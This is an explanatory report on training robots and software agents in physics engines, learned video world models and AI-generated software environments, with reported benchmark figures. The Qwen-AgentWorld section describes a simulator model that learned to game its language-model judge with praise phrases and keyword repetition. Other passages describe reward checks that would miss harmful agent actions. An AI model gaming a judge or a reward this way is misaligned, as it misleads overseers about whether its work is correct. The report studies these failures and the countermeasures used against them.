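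The breadth of this training explains part of the difference, but walking is also well suited to training in a physics engine. The manufacturer knows the robot's dimensions and masses, and the ground is usually hard. A walking policy can rely mainly on sensors in the robot's own body, which are easier to simulate than camera images. It can also correct a slightly bad step with the next one, while a robot plugging in a cable has less room for error.

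More elaborate movement seems to transfer too. Skild AI reports that its S1 system played real-world soccer after drills based on human movement and then more than 140 years of simulated matches against itself (Humanoids Daily, *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer*, 2026). Such training may also be starting to need less computing. *SuperMimic* teaches a humanoid to copy human motion by training a world model on data from a conventional contact simulator and having the policy practise in the world model. The method took three hours on one graphics chip to beat the score in simulation of an earlier system that had trained for seven days on 128 somewhat less powerful chips. The policy also ran on a real robot. However, the world model can only be as accurate as the simulator that supplied its data.

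### Scenes, tasks and scoring rules written by AI

Building a simulated kitchen by hand is slow, because someone has to model each object, place it and write a rule for success. Since most of this is code, language models can do much of it. In *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), a language model generates large numbers of test scenes, and a model that interprets images judges the robot's performance in them. The project also released more than 10,000 hours of artificial training data covering over 200 tasks. *Genie Sim 3.0* reports that, under controlled conditions, policies trained on this data worked on real robots without further training.

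A language model can also write the reward function, as in the Eureka method. For the cup, it might write a program that gives points for moving towards the shelf, more points for leaving the cup upright, and a penalty for squeezing too hard. The engineers train a policy with this reward, give the results to the language model and ask for a better version. They still need to check the reward, because if the points for getting close are too generous, the robot may learn to hold the cup near the shelf forever.

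Some companies have measured how training in generated scenes affects real robots' performance. Horizon Robotics' *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* describes training a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model was trained by reinforcement learning in 100 scenes made by a generative model. The company reports that this training, combined with domain randomization, raised success on real robots from 21.7 to 75 per cent. Its tests also showed that training in more scenes improved performance in new ones, so the variety of scenes was useful even if none perfectly copied a real room.

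A generated scene can still be easier than the real task. In NVIDIA's *SimFoundry*, a system that builds simulations automatically, one policy succeeded in 28 per cent of simulated attempts and 16 per cent of real ones, a sim-to-real gap of 12 percentage points. Anyone relying on the simulator would have expected almost twice as many successes.

### SimEX

*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator known to be inaccurate and corrects it after each real attempt. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, builds a rough simulation from a photograph of the workspace, a description of the objects and a library of three-dimensional shapes. It then develops a toolbox containing functions for seeing and moving, and a guide to their use that includes known failures. To carry out a task, a language model reads the toolbox and writes a program for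 the robot.

In the first stage, the agent works only in simulation. It invents tasks, varies properties such as mass, friction and object position, and writes a success test for each task. When it finds a weakness, it improves the toolbox using about ten examples of that weakness, while repeating old tasks to avoid losing earlier skills. Four copies of this process run in parallel, each with 20 rounds of improvement and more than five hours of the agent's thinking time.

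The second stage begins with one attempt on the real robot. The agent then runs the same program in the simulator and adjusts the simulator until it reproduces the behavior that mattered, such as a plate slipping. Next, the agent thinks of several explanations for the failure, writes four possible repairs and tries them in simulation before choosing one for the next real attempt. Each task gets five real attempts, which take about ten minutes of robot time in total.

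Hu and colleagues then froze the toolbox and tested it ten times on each of three real tasks. The robot put four plates into a box in all ten trials, folded a towel in half in eight, and scanned and stored two objects in eight. Overall, the toolbox developed with both kinds of practice succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. A toolbox developed in the first stage alone succeeded in 2 of 30, and an agent that learned only from the five real attempts, without simulation, succeeded in 3 of 30.

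For larger comparisons, Hu and colleagues used a second physics engine in place of the real world. On seven scanning tasks, the full method succeeded 85 per cent of the time. Success fell to 58 per cent without the simulator in the second stage, and to 24 per cent when the agent had practised only on a fixed target in the first stage instead of inventing its own tasks. Cloth was harder, and even the full method succeeded less than 50 per cent of the time on two of the towel-folding tasks.

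This is good evidence that a rough simulator can reduce the number of real attempts a robot needs, though it comes from a single type of robot. Each task had ten trials, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 45 to 97 per cent. A person also had to reset the scene between real attempts. The simulator reduced the slow part of robot training to a few minutes per task but did not remove it.

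SimEX and Goldberg's experiment both combine a general AI model with a conventional physics engine. Lorica concludes from Goldberg's work that narrowly defined industrial jobs may not need a learned world model, and that companies selling one should show what it adds. The failed trial with the metal bar doesn't settle whether such jobs need a learned model, because a model trained on video would also have had to guess the bar's mass.

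### From one real task to thousands of variations

World Labs is combining learned models with robot simulation. In July 2026 it bought SceniX, a company that turns real robot tasks into simulations. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the resulting "real-to-sim-to-real" engine. The company records the robot, its sensors, the objects and demonstrations of the task, and reconstructs them as an interactive simulation. It can check the simulation by running the same sequence of movements there and in the real world and comparing what happens. It then varies the lighting, clutter, physics, camera angle and starting positions to produce thousands of versions of the task.

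World Labs says that policies trained entirely in these simulations worked on real robots at five tasks: routing a power cord around a refrigerator, plugging and unplugging cables, moving test tubes, and picking single markers and single pencils out of a pile. Each policy ran for an hour without human intervention. Cables are a demanding test because they bend and stay in contact with other things. These are the company's own demonstrations, and running for an hour without intervention doesn't show how often the robots succeeded. The company's claim of "zero real-world training data" applies only to the policies, because the simulator was built from recordings of the real task.

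The company also tested whether simulated trials can show which of two policies is better. The task was for a robot to pass a cube from one hand to the other. The company ran 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials for each version of a policy, and reports that the versions ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality. Half of the real trials used cube positions outside the training range. With 50 trials in each half, a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the real trials could not reliably separate versions of similar quality.

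### Language models in a simulated humanoid

Simulators can also test AI models that were not trained for a particular robot. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote (Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

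OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. A model's score may depend on how it is connected to the robot. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, and did better when they supervised a controller trained for the robot.

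The 61 successes in simulation don't show whether the same programs would work on a real G1, where a fall can break a hand and a dish's friction may differ from the value set in the engine. The laundry and water tasks also depend on cloth and water, the two materials that engines simulate least reliably, so a failure on those tasks could be partly due to the simulator, and a success might not carry over to a real robot.

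*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups. In simulation, the model came close to the maximum score on some benchmarks when it could study recorded demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On one set of precise two-handed tasks, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, because it could detect mistakes and try again. The real robots were good at picking things up from a table but had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. They could also retry much less than in simulation, because of safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time.

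## Simulators learned from video and sensor data

A neural network trained on recordings can learn how a towel folds or a cup slips, even if nobody has written the equations or measured the friction. But engineers can't look up the friction the network uses, so they have to check its predictions against reality.

### Predicting the next image

Suppose engineers record a robot arm for ten hours, storing a camera image and the motor command ten times a second. This gives them 360,000 training examples. In each one, the input is the last few images and the current command, and the correct answer is the image the camera took next. Nobody has to label anything, because the recording already contains the answers. The training algorithm adjusts the network f until its prediction ô comes close to the real image o:

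ô_{t+1} = f(o_{t−H}, …, o_t, a_t),

where a is the command and H the number of earlier images. The earlier images show, for example, how fast the cup is moving.

To use the network as a simulator, the engineers give it a real starting image and let a policy choose a command. The network predicts the next image, the policy responds with another command, and the cycle repeats. After the first few steps, the network works only from its own predictions.

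Some outcomes are uncertain, such as whether a cup pushed to the edge of a shelf will fall. If the network must predict a single image and is trained to minimize squared error, its best prediction is an average of the possible images, with one faint cup on the shelf and another on the floor. Many video models avoid this by using *diffusion*. They start from random noise and remove it in several steps, guided by the earlier images and the command, until a sharp image remains. Different starting noise can produce the other outcome.

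### What the models keep and what they discard

Most of an image is irrelevant to an agent's task. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained networks to compress what an agent observes into a short list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and to predict how it would change. Their agents could then practise entirely inside the predictions (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). The Dreamer agents later extended this method from simple control tasks to many domains with a single algorithm. DeepMind's MuZero discarded even more information and predicted only what it needed for planning, such as how good a position was. It reached superhuman performance in several domains without being given the rules.

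Compression reduces computation, but the training objective determines which details the model keeps. A model trained to reproduce whole images may keep the wallpaper and lose a hairline crack in a cup, because the crack covers so few pixels. A model trained only to predict the reward for shelving cups may lose their color, and then it can't help when the next task is to fetch the red cup.

Yann LeCun's *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) never draws the next image at all. An encoder E turns each image into abstract features, and a predictor F learns to minimise

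‖ F(E(o_t), a_t) − E(o_{t+1}) ‖².

An encoder that gave every image the same features would make this error zero, so the training must also prevent that. This Week in Robotic Learning's *The General Purpose World Model Labs* compares the approach to picturing a goal in a soccer match without picturing every blade of grass. Engineers can give a robot a photograph of the cup on the shelf, and the robot can search for the actions whose predicted features come closest to the photograph's. But a policy that expects camera images can't practise in such a model directly, and a person can't watch the rollout for mistakes.

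Video models predict complete images. For *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) took a video generator with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it further on 95,599 recordings of a robot arm in 564 scenes. Their model receives the 15 commands for the next second and seven earlier images spaced one or two seconds apart. It predicts the views of three cameras at once, including one on the robot's wrist. With a single outside camera, such models sometimes show an object snapping into the gripper before anything has touched it. Adding the wrist view makes this much rarer. The model also ties each command to its own image. When Guo and colleagues removed this link, the squared error in the wrist view roughly doubled.

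The different views in a video model can still disagree about where the cup is, because the model doesn't store the geometry of the scene. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, describe a model called 3D World Simulator that predicts the geometry itself. It works as follows:

1. Several depth cameras produce a cloud of up to 300,000 colored points, which an encoder compresses into a grid of 32 by 16 by 32 cells. Each cell is one or two centimetres across and holds eight numbers.
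2. A second network predicts the next grid from the last five grids and the robot's action.
3. A decoder turns the grid back into fine points and attaches a small colored blob to each, so a computer can draw the scene from any angle.

Readings from touch sensors on the robot's fingertips appear as points in the same space. The model runs at 50 steps a second on one graphics card. Its average geometric error over 200 predicted steps was 26 per cent lower than that of the best video model in the comparison. However, it covers a workspace only about half a metre wide and assumes that everything outside is static or easy to calculate.

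A three-dimensional scene can have geometry without physics. When the newsletter's author tried one that World Labs had generated, it felt weightless, and the viewer floated through the objects.

### Practising and planning inside a model

The simplest use of a world model is to produce more training data. Wang and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks on a real two-armed robot and another 100 in their simulator. The tasks were to put a plug into a socket, fold a cloth and push a T-shaped block into position. They trained four types of imitation policy on each set and tested them on the real robot. They report that policies trained only on simulated data did about as well as those trained on real data. On the plug task, where one hand hides most of the socket, policies trained on simulated data with touch readings did much better than those trained on real data without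 them.

This is a strong result for the quality of the simulated data, but the simulator hasn't yet reduced the need for real recordings. To build it, the team first recorded about 200 real episodes, or two hours, of every task, twice as many episodes as the policies trained on real data needed. The extra recording would be worthwhile if engineers used the simulator to produce thousands of demonstrations or to add a camera angle that nobody had recorded. The team did the latter for the T-shaped block.

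A policy can also improve by training on its own simulated attempts. Guo and colleagues ran an existing policy in Ctrl-World, rewording its instructions or changing its starting position because it otherwise tended to repeat the same movement. People picked out the successful attempts from the generated videos, and the team trained the policy to imitate them. Success on tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent. Much of this gain probably came from following instructions better, such as picking up the right object, since Ctrl-World still fails on precise physical interactions.

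*World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robot policies by reinforcement learning inside a world model. Its developers test the trained policies on real robot arms, at a station where the arms reset their own scenes, and in a world model, for up to 40 steps at a time. An AI model that interprets images judges five times whether the robot succeeded in the simulated run, and the majority verdict counts. Voting corrects random errors, but it can't correct a judge that consistently counts failures as successes. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked a similar judge on 48 recordings of real robots, half of them failures. The judge counted six of the 24 failures as successes and made no other mistakes. If such a judge supplied the reward during training, a policy that failed every time would still receive a reward in about a quarter of its attempts.

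In planning, the robot uses the model while it works. It proposes many short sequences of actions, simulates each, and carries out the beginning of the best one, then takes a new real image and repeats the process. Model errors do the least harm in this use of a world model, because each new image replaces the previous prediction. Wang and colleagues used planning to move a cloth, a rope, a piece of foam and a toy sloth with an arm that was absent from the training data. Planning also works with coarser actions. Yang cites earlier systems that planned long jobs, such as lining up everything on a table, using sentences as actions and leaving the individual movements to another controller.

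Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark for world models, points out that planning and training both assume that a given series of actions leads to the same range of outcomes in the model as in reality. Developers rarely test this directly and more often check whether the model's videos look plausible.

### Ranking policies before a hardware test

The most thoroughly tested use of video models is to predict which robot policies will do well. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the quality of such a test as the correlation

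ρ = Corr( S_real(π), S_wm(π) ),

where S is the success rate of policy π in reality or in the world model. A value of 1 means that the two sets of scores lie on a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested three robot policies on 17 tasks in a world model. Each rollout began with one real photograph, and a language model judged the resulting video. The oldest policy, RT-1-X, succeeded 18.5 per cent of the time in reality and 15.5 per cent in the world model. Octo succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time in reality and 23.8 per cent in the world model, and OpenVLA 70.6 and 67.4 per cent. The world-model tests took less than an hour of computing, whereas tests on real robots can take days.

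The simulated averages are very close to the real ones, and the simulator ranks the three policies correctly. But OpenVLA is so much better than the others that almost any usable simulator would rank it first. RT-1-X and Octo differ by only 1.5 percentage points in the real trials, and ten trials per task are too few to establish which is better. The correlation between simulated and real results on individual tasks was 0.78.

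Later papers report higher figures. *ProWorld* (2026) predicts several camera views and uses feedback about the robot's own position. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* compared 4,188 simulated rollouts of eight policies with RoboArena, a public ranking based on real trials. *RoboScape* (2025) adds physical information to its video model's training, but its test compared the model with a conventional simulator, using versions of a single policy saved at different stages of training.

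| World model | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WorldGym | Real robots: 3 policies, 17 tasks | 0.78 |
| ProWorld | Real robots: 12 policy–task pairs | 0.95 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, in ProWorld's test | The same 12 pairs | 0.67 |
| Ctrl-World, in ProWorld's test | The same 12 pairs | 0.33 |
| Model in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation* | RoboArena ranking: 8 policies | 0.989 |
| RoboScape | Conventional simulator | 0.953 |

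Ctrl-World's low score is a reason to be cautious about all the other scores. Guo and colleagues had reported that Ctrl-World ranked policies accurately, but it did badly when ProWorld's developers tested it on 12 pairs of their own. The tasks a developer chooses probably favor its own model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a new policy that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

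Simulated success rates can also be inaccurate even when they correlate highly with real ones. ProWorld's results follow the line y = 0.82x + 10.53, where x is the real success rate and y the simulated one, both in per cent. A policy that always fails in reality would therefore score about 11 per cent in the model, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would score 84. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) likewise found that both world models it tested made tasks easier than they really were. Engineers can use such a model to discard the worst of 20 candidate policies, but not to certify that the best one is safe.

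### Physical laws or familiar patterns

A model that has learned how objects move should be right even when a robot does something unusual, whereas one that has only learned what robot videos usually look like will predict what usually happens. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, ran a test that helps to tell these apart. They used a conventional simulator in place of reality, so they knew the true success rates. Their video model had learned partly from recordings of the robot policy OpenVLA in that simulator. It underestimated this familiar policy's success rates on four groups of tasks, giving 16 to 69 per cent when the true rates were 47 to 91 per cent.

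They then added random noise to OpenVLA's movements, which made it clumsy in ways the recordings didn't show. With a little noise, its true success rate was 9 per cent, but the video model estimated 50 per cent. At two higher noise levels, the true rates were 6 and 0 per cent, and the model's estimates were 28 and 12 per cent. The video model ranked the three noise levels correctly, but it often showed a flailing arm completing the task. It seems to have been completing a familiar pattern, since in most of its training videos an arm that reached for an object ended up holding it.

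The same experiments also contain evidence of generalisation. When Quevedo and colleagues moved a robot arm along one axis at a time, in sequences missing from the training data, the generated videos followed the commands closely. The errors appeared when the arm touched objects. In one video an orange vanished, and in another an object turned into something else. They attribute the errors to recordings having far more images of an arm moving through the air than of it touching things.

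Later models still lose objects. *ProWorld* compared several video models and found that after about 20 seconds, objects disappeared and grasps were misplaced. Ctrl-World shows a similar weakness. On a benchmark of predicted videos, it scored 93 for depth accuracy and 84 for perspective, but 63 for interaction quality and 48 for trajectory accuracy. The four scores measure different things, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the model is evidently better at drawing a scene than at predicting where things will go.

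Google's Genie models are the best-known attempt to simulate any kind of world. The first version, from 2024, learned from unlabelled video without a game engine (gen-ai.news, *Genie 4*, 2026). Genie 4, released in October 2026, produces interactive worlds with sound and talking characters. Google's Gemini models run in the background to keep these worlds consistent, but errors still appear in longer sessions (gen-ai.news, *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs*, 2026). In one example, a visitor turns a corner in a castle and comes back to find an extra tower (Popular AI, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, 2026). Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift. Only selected testers have access, so there is little outside evidence on whether Genie 4 is accurate enough to train a robot.

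Unfamiliar objects seem to be less of a problem than unfamiliar behavior, at least for a model with explicit geometry. Wang and colleagues trained a version of their simulator on Deform360, which contains 215 hours of recordings of 198 everyday objects, and held back some of the objects. Over 150 predicted steps, the error in shape and position was 9.6 millimetres for objects in the training data and 12.1 for the held-out objects. A model that had memorised the training objects would presumably have done much worse on the new ones. The quality of the predicted images fell more, since the model had to generate the appearance of objects it had no data on.

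Together, these tests suggest that the models learn patterns that hold beyond their training recordings, but only for the kinds of events that the recordings show often. For example, the models predict an arm's path well but are poor at predicting failed grasps.

### What the recordings leave out

Mass is often invisible in video, as it was with Goldberg's metal bar, so a video model's estimate of a carton's weight is only a guess. Force is invisible too. A gripper holding a ceramic cup with 3 newtons of force looks the same as one holding it with 7. Touch sensors help measure force, which is one reason Wang and colleagues included them, but they can't measure the weight of a carton the robot hasn't picked up yet.

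Most video, including the many online clips of people handling cups, also lacks a record of motor commands. Yang suggests training a second network on the small amount of labelled data to infer which action led from one image to the next, then using it to label the rest. Alternatively, the network can learn its own set of actions to explain the changes between images. Both methods can recover the direction in which a hand moved, but not how hard it pressed.

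Even with labelled recordings, a network may not learn how commands affect outcomes if most of the recordings show success. When nearly every reach ends with the cup in the gripper, the network can predict the next image quite well without using the command. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* argues that current designs fail to capture how actions cause outcomes, even with extra examples of failure. Its own model therefore processes commands in the same way as images and words. Extra failures do help somewhat. When ProWorld's developers added recordings of failed attempts, the score that the model would give to a hopeless policy fell from about 18 to 11 per cent.

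Learned simulators also drift, because each predicted image becomes part of the next input. A slightly misplaced cup can become a badly misplaced one. Developers counter this by training the model under the conditions in which it will run. Wang and colleagues made their model predict several steps in a row from its own output and penalised the error at every step. They also added noise to the earlier states to teach it to handle imperfect input. NVIDIA also trains its newest Cosmos 3 models on their own generated history, as O’Shei explains in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (2026).

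People and software can both miss physical errors in a convincing video. Quevedo and colleagues found that people's judgments of whether 128 generated videos matched the originals had correlations of only about 0.4 with three standard measures of image similarity. A video can match the original almost everywhere and still be wrong where a finger touches a cup.

One of the Cosmos 3 models, Sim-Transfer, avoids part of this problem by using a conventional engine for the physics. The engine calculates contacts, distances and the outlines of objects, and the network turns these into realistic camera images. Another, Sim-Bimanual, predicts the images directly from 59 joint values. O'Shei thinks combining the network with a physics engine is far more reliable for checking robot policies. That is plausible for rigid objects, though he gives no measurements, and the combination still has the engine's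 difficulties with cloth and liquids.

### Would larger models solve the problem?

A common reply is that today's world models are small and have too little data. The training loss of Yang's four video models was still falling at the largest size, 8 billion parameters. More data helps as well. When Quevedo and colleagues moved to a larger set of robot recordings, the average squared error fell from 0.015 to 0.010. World Labs says in *Atlas* (2026) that its model of the same name, which generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes, also improves with more computing. Scale should improve guesses about hidden properties too. A model that has learned from millions of cartons will estimate the weight of a carton of milk more accurately.

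But the loss is an average over every pixel, and most pixels are irrelevant to the task. In a 256 by 256 image, the gap between a fingertip and a cup might cover 30 of the 65,536 pixels, or 0.05 per cent. A larger model could lower its loss by drawing the grain of the table more sharply while still showing the cup rise without the finger touching it.

The loss also depends on which recordings the developers use to measure it. If these mostly show competent robots, the loss is a poor guide to what the model will predict for an agent at the start of reinforcement learning, whose movements are closer to the noisy ones that Quevedo and colleagues tested. Yang writes that how well these models generalise is poorly understood, and that it is unclear whether more data or better designs would fix the problem. A direct test would be to train the same policy separately in each of her four models and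 count how often each trained version puts a real cup on a real shelf.

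## AI-built simulations of computers, websites and office tools

An online shop's order system is in one respect easier to simulate than a kitchen, because people wrote its rules and a program can copy them exactly. But most such systems are private, and a company won't let an untrained agent practise on its live orders. Developers therefore need large numbers of imitation systems, and they now use AI to build them in two ways. A language model can write a program that serves as the environment before training starts, or it can act as the environment during training and write a reply to each of the agent's actions.

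### One cancelled order in two simulators

Suppose a customer wants to cancel order 4512, for two mugs at $19 each, and the agent calls a tool named "cancel_order" with that number. In an executable environment, the tool is a short function. It looks up the order in a database and returns an error if the order doesn't exist or has already left the warehouse. Otherwise it changes five entries:

| Entry | Before | After |
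|---|---|---|
| Order status | processing | cancelled |
| Mugs in stock | 12 | 14 |
| Refund owed | $0 | $38 |
| Time of cancellation | empty | the current time |
| Activity log | no entry for this order | a new entry |

The function then returns a message such as "Order 4512 cancelled". If the agent checks the stock 20 steps later, another function reads the number 14 from the database.

In a generated environment, a language model replaces the function, and often the database too. The model receives a description of the shop, the earlier actions and replies, and the new call, and it writes what a real system would plausibly return. It will probably write the same message as the function would. But 20 steps later it has to work out the number of mugs from the transcript, and if the original 12 isn't in the transcript, it can only make up a number.

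A language model can imitate a system without anyone having to program it, including systems that nobody could program in full, such as a search engine with results for any query.

### Writing the environment as a program

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) automated the executable method. It starts from existing collections of written tasks for AI models. A language model picks out the tasks that depend on stored data and identifies the kind of system each belongs to, such as an order system or a calendar. The model then plans what the system must store, which rules apply and which tools the agent gets, and writes all this as a Python program. The environments have about 19 tools each.

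Two more agents test every program. One can't see the code and makes 100 varied calls, including some that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the code and compares the database before and after each call to decide whether the tool behaved properly. Song and colleagues kept the 191 of 266 programs that scored at least 85 per cent, though these may still mishandle some calls. Most of the faults were ordinary programming errors, such as using the wrong type of data.

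Next, a language model fills the database and invents a task that fits it, since an agent can't cancel an order that isn't there. It splits the task into K conditions and writes a function to check each one in the final database. The reward is

reward = (number of checks passed) / K.

For the mugs, three functions might check the order's status, the refund and the stock, so an agent that forgot the refund would get two thirds of the marks. The functions don't check the steps the agent took, which allows for different valid solutions. They also don't detect damage they weren't written to check for, so an agent that also cancelled all the customer's other orders could still get full marks.

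An environment costs about $1 to make and a task about 6 cents, so the whole collection, with around 7,000 tasks, would cost roughly $700.

Song and colleagues trained small Qwen models to imitate a larger model's work in 140 of the environments, then trained them by reinforcement learning in the other 51. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.9 to 41.9 on BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn, a tool-use benchmark, and from 38.2 to 44.8 on Tau-Bench, which covers retail and airline customer service. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage raised the BFCL score to 37.6, so the gain didn't come only from copying a stronger model. For a 4-billion-parameter model, training on the half of the environments most similar to BFCL's worked about as well as training on the least similar half, so the models seem to have learned general habits of using tools.

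However, these benchmarks are also programs that people wrote, and in Tau-Bench a language model plays the customer. The results therefore show that skills carry over from AI-written simulators to human-written ones, but don't show whether they carry over to a company's real order system. Song and colleagues note that their environments don't include slow connections or network faults, and that the business rules a language model writes may differ from a real firm's.

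### How Qwen-AgentWorld learned to imitate software

In June 2026, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba published *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the most extensive attempt at the other method. Its two models have 35 billion and 397 billion parameters and imitate seven kinds of environment: command-line terminals, software engineering, web search, external tools, Android phones, websites and desktop operating systems. For phones, websites and desktops, they write a structured description of the screen instead of drawing it.

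The team gathered more than 10 million trajectories, or sequences of actions and replies, from real environments. They came from machines that it ran for the purpose, from public sources such as recorded terminal sessions, and from its own earlier agents. Training had three stages:

1. The models learned to predict the text of the trajectories, along with material on law, medicine, finance and other fields, because simulating a hospital's records requires some medical knowledge. Many replies only echo the request, and the team left most of these out of the training signal.
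2. The models learned from 7,094 selected examples to reason step by step before writing a reply.
3. The models practised on about 92,000 examples by reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge.

In the third stage, the judge gave each simulated reply one to five points for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The model learned to exploit this by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised the scores without making the replies more like real software's. For example, a simulated shop's reply could earn points for stating that a refund had been recorded, even if the refund was wrong.

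In response, the team added automatic checks that praise can't influence, and combined the judge's score with them in a ratio of nine to one. It also told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one answer is right, as with the contents of a file, and hid the model's reasoning from the judge. An alternative reward, in which the judge guessed whether a reply came from a real environment, hardly worked. When a simulated reply was almost identical to the real one, the judge's guess was arbitrary, so training often penalised good predictions.

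### What a score of 58.71 means

To measure accuracy, the team built a benchmark of 2,170 samples from the work of five AI agents on nine existing benchmarks. Each sample contains the history, the agent's next action and the real environment's reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real reply on the same five criteria, and the team converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100.

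The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model came first with 58.71, followed by GPT-5.4 with 58.25 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.80. Without the special training, the larger Qwen model scored 54.74. The training improved the smaller model more, raising its score from 47.73 to 56.39.

A score of 58.71 does not mean that 58.71 per cent of the replies were right. Three different judges ranked the models almost identically, but some were consistently stricter than others. The lead over GPT-5.4 is tiny, and the Qwen models had an advantage because they had been trained on the benchmark's criteria. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so current models may well do better.

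The best scores differed by domain, at 70.10 for external tools and 68.49 for software engineering but only 37.82 for web search. A terminal's output follows largely from earlier commands, while search results depend on what millions of web pages contain that day, which no model can work out from the query.

This is also why a detailed initial state matters. In one of the team's examples, the description of a simulated computer lists its operating system, the versions of its installed programs and its 41 gigabytes of free disk space. A model given this figure can predict whether a large installation will fit. Without it, the model would most likely report success even if the disk were full, and the agent would learn that it needn't check for space. The team calls the initial state the bottleneck for training agents in the simulator.

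### Practice with difficult tools and invented facts

The tool-use experiments support this view, though they don't isolate the cause. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in the simulator and tested it with real tools. After ordinary simulated practice, its score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 on the Tool Decathlon benchmark and rose from 21.5 to 24.6 on MCPMark, about four more tasks out of 127. The team then added control instructions that specified when the simulator should return errors or withhold part of a result, and which final state counted as success. With these, the scores reached 36.1 and 33.8.

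The team concludes that the simulator's replies were too unreliable to learn from without such guidance. That may be right, but the instructions gave the simulator more information and also made the exercises harder, and either change could have helped.

Another experiment is better evidence that the simulator's quality matters. The team generated 4,000 practice environments in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. Training an agent in these environments raised its score on QwenClawBench from 47.9 to 55.0 when Qwen-AgentWorld simulated them, but left it almost unchanged at 47.8 when a general-purpose Qwen model did.

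For web search, the team created 1,000 invented worlds, such as a 2029 smartphone market with real brands and imaginary models. Each world had a database of 300 to 500 rows of consistent facts, and database queries supplied the correct answers. Qwen-AgentWorld simulated the search engine. The team instructed it to reveal only part of an answer in each result's summary, so that the agent had to open pages and search again. Because the facts were invented, the agent couldn't answer from memory and was less likely to mistake a made-up search result for a fact about the real world.

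The team then tested the agent on WideSearch, which consists of 200 tasks that involve filling in a table from the real web. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the agent's entries that are right and R the share of the required entries that it found. Practice in the invented worlds raised F1 from 34.0 to 50.3 per cent. An identical agent that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6 per cent.

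Simulated practice worked well for search, even though the simulator was least accurate there. Its benchmark score for search was low because it couldn't reproduce the facts on real web pages. An invented world has no such facts to reproduce, so the simulator only had to stay consistent with its database and return results that looked and behaved like real ones.

The comparison covers only one agent, one benchmark and the first 60 training steps, so it doesn't establish that simulated search is better practice than real search. The exercises also differed. The agent trained in the invented worlds went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4, because the search summaries left out so much. The agent trained with the live search engine went down to 1.5, because real summaries often contained enough. Opening more pages probably helps to fill a large table, but it would waste time on a simple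 question. A fairer test would shorten the live search engine's summaries in the same way. If the gap then disappeared, the harder exercise would explain it.

The invented worlds still required real data, because the simulator had learned from recordings of real searches. The team doesn't present cost as the reason for using the simulator. The gain was smaller for a stronger agent with 397 billion parameters, whose score rose from 70.1 to 74.0.

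### Does learning to predict make a better agent?

The Qwen team also reports that learning to predict environments makes a model a better agent. A 35-billion-parameter model improved on seven agent benchmarks after the reinforcement learning stage, without any practice as an agent. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, rose from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent. The team attributes the improvement to the model now predicting the consequences of an action before taking it. Its explicit predictions during these tasks were right 78.3 per cent of the time, up from 69.9.

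Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this kind of explanation on a smaller scale. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict replies in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. One copy earned reward for matching the true next reply, and another for matching a reply from a different moment in the game. For a third, a virtual coin toss decided the reward. Each copy then played the game with a list of permitted actions.

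| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Tasks completed on one attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 |
| True replies | 57.0 | 37.3 |
| Mismatched replies | 27.3 | 34.6 |
| Coin toss | 52.8 | 30.4 |

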